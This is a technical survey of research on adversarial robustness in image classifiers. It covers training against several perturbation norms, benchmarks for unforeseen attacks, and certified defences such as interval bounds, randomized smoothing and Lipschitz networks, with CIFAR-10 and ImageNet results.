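Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in six ways and tested each network with many attacks on 1,000 images. The perturbation budgets were 0.03 for L∞ (just under 8/255), 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column counts only images that the network classified correctly under every attack.

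| Training attacks | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| L2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| L1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Three attacks, keeping the worst | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Three attacks, keeping all | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| One attack that combines the norms | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

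Training on L∞ attacks protected the network almost as well against L2 attacks as training on L2 attacks did. Training on L2 attacks protected it much less against L∞ attacks, with a robust accuracy of 28.3% compared with 50.7% for L∞ training. Part of the difference comes from the attack budgets, because a change that uses the full L∞ budget is more than three times as large, in L2 distance, as the L2 budget allows.

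The L1-only row is poor evidence about transfer because training against L1 attacks failed. The network kept 69.1% accuracy against an L1 version of PGD but only 8.4% against an attack that uses no gradients.

L1 training worked better in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019), which used smaller CIFAR-10 budgets of 4/255 for L∞ and about 7.8 for L1. A wide network trained on L1 attacks had 66.2% accuracy against them and 53.4% against L∞ attacks. One trained on L∞ attacks had 71.0% accuracy against them but 16.4% against L1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh also rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels. The L∞-trained network had about 9% accuracy against these changes, barely above an ordinary network's 5.9%. A network trained on rotations and shifts was not robust to L∞ attacks.

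### A model in which two kinds conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in a simple model, robustness to one kind of attack rules out robustness to another. Each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and *d* + 1 coordinates. The first coordinate, *x*₀, equals *y* with some fixed probability of at least one half and −*y* otherwise. The others are weak evidence of the class:

$$x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

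where α is a positive constant. With 10,000 weak coordinates and α = 3, η is only 0.03, but the sign of their sum gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

The theorem covers an L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η and an L1 attacker with a budget of 2. Any classifier's robust errors against the two attackers average at least 50%, so no classifier does better on this average than one that always gives the same answer.

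The proof compares two attacked examples. An L∞ attacker takes an example of the first class and shifts every weak coordinate by 2η, so the weak coordinates now point to the second class while *x*₀ is unchanged. An L1 attacker takes an example of the second class and uses its whole budget to reverse *x*₀, leaving the weak coordinates unchanged. If *x*₀ pointed to the right class equally often in both classes before the attacks, the two kinds of attacked example have the same distribution. Any answer that is correct for one is therefore wrong for the other, and the classifier's accuracies against the two attacks add up to 100%.

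A second theorem covers rotations and shifts, which can hide *x*₀ among the weak coordinates by moving it to any of *N* positions. The average error against this attack and the L∞ attack is then at least 50% minus a term proportional to 1/√*N*. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction gives 49 positions.

Photographs don't divide neatly into one strong feature and many weak ones, and Tramèr and Boneh don't claim their model proves that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. The conflict is much milder in their own CIFAR-10 networks.

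### Training on several kinds at once

A trainer can attack each image in several ways and train on either the most harmful result or all of them. Using the most harmful result, Tramèr and Boneh reached 61.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, counting an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under both L∞ and L1 attacks. If training against one attack did not interfere with robustness to the other, a single network could have reached 66.2%, the lower of the accuracies of two networks each trained and tested on one of the attacks. With rotations and shifts in place of L1 attacks, accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 71.0% for a network trained and tested only on L∞ attacks.

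Both networks trained on L∞ and L1 attacks fitted their CIFAR-10 training images completely. Adding a second kind of attack therefore widened the robust generalization gap. Tramèr and Boneh suggest the networks memorized more because they could not learn features that resist both attacks.

The result on MNIST was worse. Networks trained separately for each attack type reached 91.1% accuracy against L∞ attacks, 78.5% against L1 and 71.8% against L2, but the best network trained on all three classified only 52.4% of images correctly under all three. This was partly because the first layer learned to threshold pixels at 0.3, the size of the L∞ budget, much as Schmidt and colleagues had built in by hand. An L2 attack can push a black pixel past that threshold, but the gradient doesn't reflect this until the pixel crosses it. The L∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy under L2 PGD but only 14.0%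 under an attack that doesn't use gradients.

Maini and colleagues reduced the problem by training on one attack that combines all three norms. At each iteration, the attack computes an L∞, an L2 and an L1 step from the current image, projects each result back into its own budget, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. On MNIST, this raised accuracy against all attacks from 42.1% to 58.4%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against L1 attacks was 53.0%, compared with 16.0% for a model trained only on L∞ attacks, while accuracy against L∞ attacks was less than three points lower. Adding a known kind of attack to training can work well, but the computation for the attacks grows in proportion to the number of kinds.

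An attacker can also combine kinds of attack that the network trained on. Tramèr and Boneh applied part of the allowed rotation and shift, then used the remaining fraction of the L∞ budget. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, even though both networks had trained on each kind separately. Combining L∞ and L1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

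### Leaderboard gains under an untrained attack

Huang and colleagues report AutoAttack results for recent CIFAR-10 networks trained at L∞ 8/255 and tested at both that budget and L2 0.5. Comparing the two sets of results shows whether networks that do better on the main benchmark also resist other attacks better.

| Network | Synthetic images | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's 28-10 | 20 million | 67.31 | 70.25 |
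| Wang's 70-16 | 50 million | 70.69 | 69.78 |
| Peng's modified 70-16 | 50 million | 71.07 | 68.71 |
| Vision transformer | 50 million | 71.31 | 72.00 |
| Vision transformer with diffusion features | 50 million | 72.03 | 73.68 |

Peng's changes to the network design raised robust accuracy by 0.38 points on the benchmark but lowered it by 1.07 points against the L2 attack. Wang's larger network was half a point worse than the smaller one against L2 attacks, despite its higher benchmark score. Chance could explain part of these small losses, but the benchmark gains did not carry over. Matching a diffusion model's features improved robust accuracy in both tests, and by more against the attack not used in training.

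On ImageNet, which of two networks is more robust can depend on the kind of attack. With synthetic images and diffusion features, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B reached 56.42% robust accuracy at L∞ 4/255, compared with 55.53% for a vision transformer. At an L2 budget of 2, the transformer was ahead by 55.81% to 47.64%. A leaderboard that tests only L∞ attacks would therefore rank these two networks in the wrong order for a defender who expects L2 attacks.

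### Attacks the developer did not foresee

L∞, L2 and L1 attacks are fairly closely related, because they all add something to each colour value. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark with more varied attacks that developers are meant to keep out of training. The six attacks are L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise. The attacker optimizes each one, for instance by choosing the brightness and direction of the snowflakes.

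For each attack, the benchmark adds up a network's accuracy at six strengths, divides by the total that training directly on that attack can achieve, and multiplies by 100. A score of 100 therefore means that the network does as well as networks trained on that attack. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes.

| L∞ budget in training | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ | Average unforeseen score |
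|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

L∞ training tripled the average score against unforeseen attacks, so it gives some general protection. But raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 improved the score against L∞ attacks and lowered the score against unforeseen ones. Kang and colleagues interpret this as the network fitting L∞ perturbations too closely, which resembles overfitting to a kind of attack rather than to particular images.

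L2 training did better, scoring up to 50.7 against unforeseen attacks. It helped substantially against every held-out attack except fog. Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice as much computation and raised the best score only to 50.9.

Methods other than adversarial training gave some protection. AugMix, which blends random alterations of each training image, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing clean accuracy. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion images raised its score by less, from 13.4 to 19.0.

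### The average and the worst case

A network can do well on average across attacks and still fail almost completely against one of them. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. A network's score against each attack was its accuracy divided by that of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack, multiplied by 100. The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30. Every network therefore had an accuracy of at most about 3% against at least one of the 180 attacks, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

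The worst-case score is strict because a single strong attack determines it. But some kinds of attack remained difficult even on average across all strengths. The best average score was 38.48 for elastic warping and 50.35 for another attack that moves pixels slightly.

The network with the best average was trained on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. The runner-up was trained only on L2 attacks and averaged 65.44, 2.3 points lower. Both used the same 28-10 architecture but different extra training images, so the comparison is rough. The small gap is consistent with the small gain Kang and colleagues got from adding a second norm to training.

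Methods for improving robust accuracy on new images did not fix the worst case either. Dai and colleagues added a million synthetic images to one form of training, which substantially raised the average score but barely changed the worst-case score. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the network became less resistant to elastic warping. ResNets with 18 or 34 layers generally did better than those with 50 or 101.

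### Training on perceptual distance

In 2021, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed replacing the list of norms with one broad limit on how different two images look. Their method limits the LPIPS distance, which compares the internal activations that the two images produce in a neural network. Shifting the whole picture slightly can change many colour values a lot while keeping the LPIPS distance small, so this limit allows changes that a norm limit would rule out.

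On *MultiRobustBench*, two networks trained with the perceptual budget have the best worst-case scores, 3.30 and 3.04, but these are still too low to be useful protection. One of the two also has the best result against an attack that moves pixels slightly, which was not part of its training. Their clean accuracy is only 72.5% and 71.6%, compared with 81.5% for a network trained on the three norms without added images, and their average scores are also lower. The network designs differ, so the perceptual budget may not account for the whole loss.

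### When a list covers a kind left off it

Maini and colleagues removed L2 attacks from their combined MNIST training, and accuracy against L2 PGD fell by only 2%. PGD is a weak test on MNIST, where networks can learn to mask their gradients, but there is also a mathematical reason to expect a small drop.

Consider a linear classifier with weight vector *w*. An L∞ attacker with budget ε∞ can shift its weighted sum by ε∞‖*w*‖₁, and an L1 attacker with budget ε₁ can shift it by ε₁ times the largest absolute weight, ‖*w*‖∞. Since ‖*w*‖₂² is never more than ‖*w*‖₁‖*w*‖∞, a classifier that resists both attacks on an image also resists every L2 change up to

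$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty\,\varepsilon_1}$$

With the CIFAR-10 budgets of Maini and colleagues, this is √(0.03 × 12) = 0.6, which is more than the L2 budget of 0.5. With their MNIST budgets it is about 1.7, which is less than the L2 budget of 2. Neural networks are not linear, but the small effect of blending L∞ and L1 attacks on CIFAR-10 suggests that they behave similarly to linear models near an image.

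L2 attacks are thus easy to leave out when training on L∞ and L1 attacks, because they lie between the two. This reasoning doesn't apply to rotation or warping, which can change many colour values by far more than any of these budgets allows. A developer who trains on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks can expect fair protection against other small additive changes, but has to test spatial changes separately and probably train on them too.

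## Does training with proofs cover what training on attacks misses?

A developer who trains a network on attacks doesn't know whether a better search would find attacks that training missed. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify it as a two.

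A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a given image alters the network's answer, and it doesn't require a list of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

### Interval bounds on a small network

The simplest proofs follow a range of values through the network instead of a single value. For example, suppose an image has two values, 0.6 and 0.4, and the network has two hidden units. One unit adds the two values, the other computes the first value minus the second, and both replace negative results with zero. The score is the first unit's output minus the second's, minus 0.5, and the answer is correct if the score is positive. Without an attack, the score is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3.

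| Budget | Range of first unit | Range of second unit | Lowest score by intervals | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.0 to 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

At a budget of 0.05, the lowest possible score is positive, so no allowed change can fool the network. At 0.10, the proof fails, although the network is still robust. The interval method combines the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second. But the first occurs at an image value of 0.5 and the second at 0.7, so no attacker can produce both at once.

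If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the weights of two layers with no activation function between them, the true half-width of the output range is |*W*₂*W*₁|ε, while the interval method gives |*W*₂||*W*₁|ε. In the example with the larger budget, these are 0.2 and 0.4. The two widths are equal only if no positive and negative terms cancel in the product *W*₂*W*₁. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that if this product is a *d* × *d* matrix, exact bounds leave only 2*d* − 1 of its *d*² signs free, or 19 out of 100 when *d* is 10.

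Certified training pushes a network towards such weights. Gowal and colleagues computed the loss as if the correct class had its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. They started with a budget of zero and slowly raised it. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes, far less than ten-step PGD. Training with tighter bounds usually gives worse networks, apparently because the loss is harder to minimize. But interval training restricts the weights so much that it lowers clean accuracy.

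### Smoothing and slowly changing networks

Randomized smoothing, the method of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), works with almost any classifier. The system adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and gives the most common answer. If the most common class has probability *p*₁ and the next has *p*₂, no change with an L2 size below

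$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

alters the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The formula works because moving the image by a distance δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap. Whatever the classifier, this can lower the first probability only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − δ/σ) and raise the second only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) + δ/σ). The two meet when δ equals *r*.

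Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, used σ = 1/8 on CIFAR-10. If 90% of the noisy copies fall in one class and 10% in another, *r* is 0.16, which is enough for the usual L2 budget in this line of work, 36/255 (about 0.14). With 85% and 15%, *r* is 0.13, which is too small.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the system estimates them from samples, often thousands per image, and accepts a small, preset chance that the certificate is wrong. Smoothing also does poorly against L∞ attacks. A change of 8/255 to every colour value has an L2 size of 1.74. To certify a change that large with σ = 0.25, the network would have to give the same label to all but about two in a trillion noisy copies.

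Other researchers build networks whose output can't change by more than their input does. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use layers that never increase the L2 distance between two images. A change of size ε can then reduce the correct class's lead over any other class by at most √2·ε, so a lead above 0.20 proves that no change of size 36/255 or less can alter the prediction. Checking this takes a single forward pass.

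*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) does the same for L∞ changes. Each unit in the network outputs the largest difference between its input and a stored pattern, plus a constant. An attack within the budget can't change any unit's output by more than the budget, so a prediction is certified if the top class's score leads by more than twice the budget.

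### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table compares certified networks with the adversarially trained record at an L∞ budget of 8/255. SortNet is another design that limits how fast the output can change. Accuracies are in per cent, and a dash means there is no figure.

| Year | Training | Clean | Certified | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Interval bounds | – | 32.04 | – |
| 2020 | Interval and linear bounds | 44.73 | 32.24 | 32.64 |
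| 2021 | L∞ distance network | – | 40.06 | – |
| 2023 | SortNet, 10 million synthetic images | 54.75 | 41.78 | – |
| 2024 | Adversarial training (the record) | 93.68 | – | 73.71 |

The 2020 network, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), is also on RobustBench, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. The 2023 figure comes from *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* and still appears to be the best published result at this budget. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves this budget out of its comparison because networks built to change slowly have long performed best at it.

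Loose proofs probably explain little of the 32-point difference between SortNet and the record. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) reports that certified training gives higher clean and robust error than adversarial training. SortNet misclassifies 45% of unaltered images. It has certificates for 76% of the images it gets right, while the record network withstands AutoAttack on 79% of the images it gets right. Certified networks therefore lose accuracy mostly on unaltered images.

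De Palma and Durand (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, say the wide gap has severely limited the use of certified defences. But they found that certified training can prevent the catastrophic overfitting that can follow training on one-step attacks.

Results for L2 changes are much higher. These are the LipNeXt figures, with certified accuracy at three budgets:

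| Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

But these budgets are small. Spreading 36/255 evenly over the image changes each colour value by less than one of its 255 steps. Even 108/255 is below the usual L2 budget of 0.5. At that usual budget, Huang and colleagues' vision transformer kept 73.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, though it wasn't trained on L2 attacks.

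Synthetic images raised LipNeXt's certified accuracy by 6 points at the smallest budget and by almost 12 at the largest. Some of this gain may come from information outside CIFAR-10, because the synthetic images were filtered, and Prach and Lampert report that the filter used a model trained on 940 million images. Other networks gained less. The transformer in *LipShift* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) gained about two points. SortNet gained up to 5.3 points over the same settings without synthetic images, but only 2.1 over the best SortNet trained without them, which used dropout (randomly switching off units during training) to limit overfitting.

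A small difference in certified robustness between two networks is weak evidence that one training method is better. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that changing the random seed can shift certified robustness by more than many published methods improve it. On a dataset of Mars frost images, seeds that did well on one test set often did not do well on another.

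### Certificates on training images and on new ones

Unlike adversarial training, certified training can rule out undiscovered attacks on the training images. If such attacks caused the robust generalization gap, certified training would close it.

In Prach and Lampert's experiments, a convolutional network classified 93% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly with certificates at an L2 budget of 36/255, but only 62% of the test images. Without random cropping and similar alterations during training, the network fitted the training set almost perfectly. A simpler network without convolutions had near-perfect certified accuracy on training images even for changes seven times as large, but both networks did much worse on test images. Covering every allowed change to the training images therefore does not close the gap between training and test accuracy.

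Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved that some L∞ distance network has 100% certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set. Like Li and Li's lookup table, the network gives each image the class of the nearest training image. This works on the training set because images of different classes are more than 0.2 apart in L∞ distance, over six times the budget. But new images are usually far from any training image. Prach and Lampert estimate that it would take at least 10^31 training images to bring the nearest one even to an L2 distance of about 1.

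By changing only the loss, Prach and Lampert trained one of these network designs to either 93.2% clean accuracy with no certificates or 61.7% certified accuracy, so the design is not the main obstacle either. They think the difficulty lies in which patterns a robust network can use. To test this, they split CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 independent directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each.

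| Directions kept | Share of variation | Ordinary network, clean test accuracy | Certified training accuracy | Certified test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| First 512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The faint patterns in the third row are non-robust features, useful to an ordinary network but not to a robust one. The strongest patterns survive an attack and are enough to fit many training images, but they generalize poorly. A robust network has to rely mostly on patterns of intermediate strength.

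More data helps certified training for the same reason that it helps adversarial training. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of certified test accuracy, with total computation held constant. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) reports that for networks of this kind, the training loss becomes a better guide to the test loss as the training set grows. But for some artificial problems, no realistic amount of data is enough. Prach and Lampert constructed one with only 23 coordinates in which any method given 50,000 examples, whether it uses attacks or proofs, averages under 51% robust accuracy, even though a perfect robust classifier exists.

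At the L∞ budget of 8/255, certified networks have trouble fitting their training images, as adversarially trained networks do when they have many training images. Training SortNet with synthetic images mostly closed the gap between its clean training and test accuracy, but its certified accuracy stayed near 42%.

Certified training seems to avoid the late decline of robust overfitting. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, the last epoch always scored within half a point of the best epoch. Hu and colleagues report "robust overfitting" in LipNeXt, but they use the term to mean that larger networks trained without synthetic images had higher clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy. In both cases, a large gap can exist without a late decline.

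### Abstaining when there is no certificate

A system can compute a certificate for each new image without knowing its correct label, and it can decline to answer when it can't compute one. Menon and colleagues describe networks that have an extra output class for this purpose. The owner of an adversarially trained network could attack each incoming image instead, but a failed attack doesn't prove that every other attack would fail.

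Suppose a network classifies an image correctly, but an attacker changes the image within the budget and the network then misclassifies it. The altered image can't have a certificate for the full budget, because the original lies within that distance and gets a different answer, so the system abstains.

For the largest LipNeXt network and a budget of 36/255, this has three consequences:

- An attacker can get a wrong answer only on the 7.3% of test images that the network misclassifies without an attack.
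- The system still answers correctly on at least 68.6% of images. These have certificates for 72/255, so at least 36/255 remains after the attack.
- On the other 24.1%, an attacker may be able to force the system to abstain.

Without an attacker, the system would abstain on 11% of images that the network classifies correctly. That may be acceptable if a person can check them. Abstaining would help SortNet much less, because it misclassifies 45% of unaltered images and some of those wrong answers may have certificates.

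### The argument that certificates are not yet security

*Position* argues that certificates may give users a false sense of security. A certificate gives a distance within which the classifier's answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. A classifier that gives every image the same class could certify all of them. An attacked image can also have a certificate, so a certificate doesn't show that an image is genuine. Attackers who can see certificates can search more easily because they learn which changes are too small to work. The paper therefore recommends showing certificates only to trusted users, and treats a missing certificate as the only reliable warning.

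*Position* also considers the replies that partial protection is still an improvement and that researchers are writing for technical users, who can understand the limits. It accepts that partial protection helps, but expects the word "guarantee" to make people neglect other safeguards.

The abstention argument answers part of this objection. If the network classifies the original image correctly and the attacker stays within the budget, a wrong answer can't come with a certificate for that budget. The objection is much stronger when the attacker can make other kinds of changes. An L2 certificate with radius 36/255 covers an L∞ change of only about 0.65/255, less than a tenth of the usual L∞ budget, and it doesn't cover most rotations.
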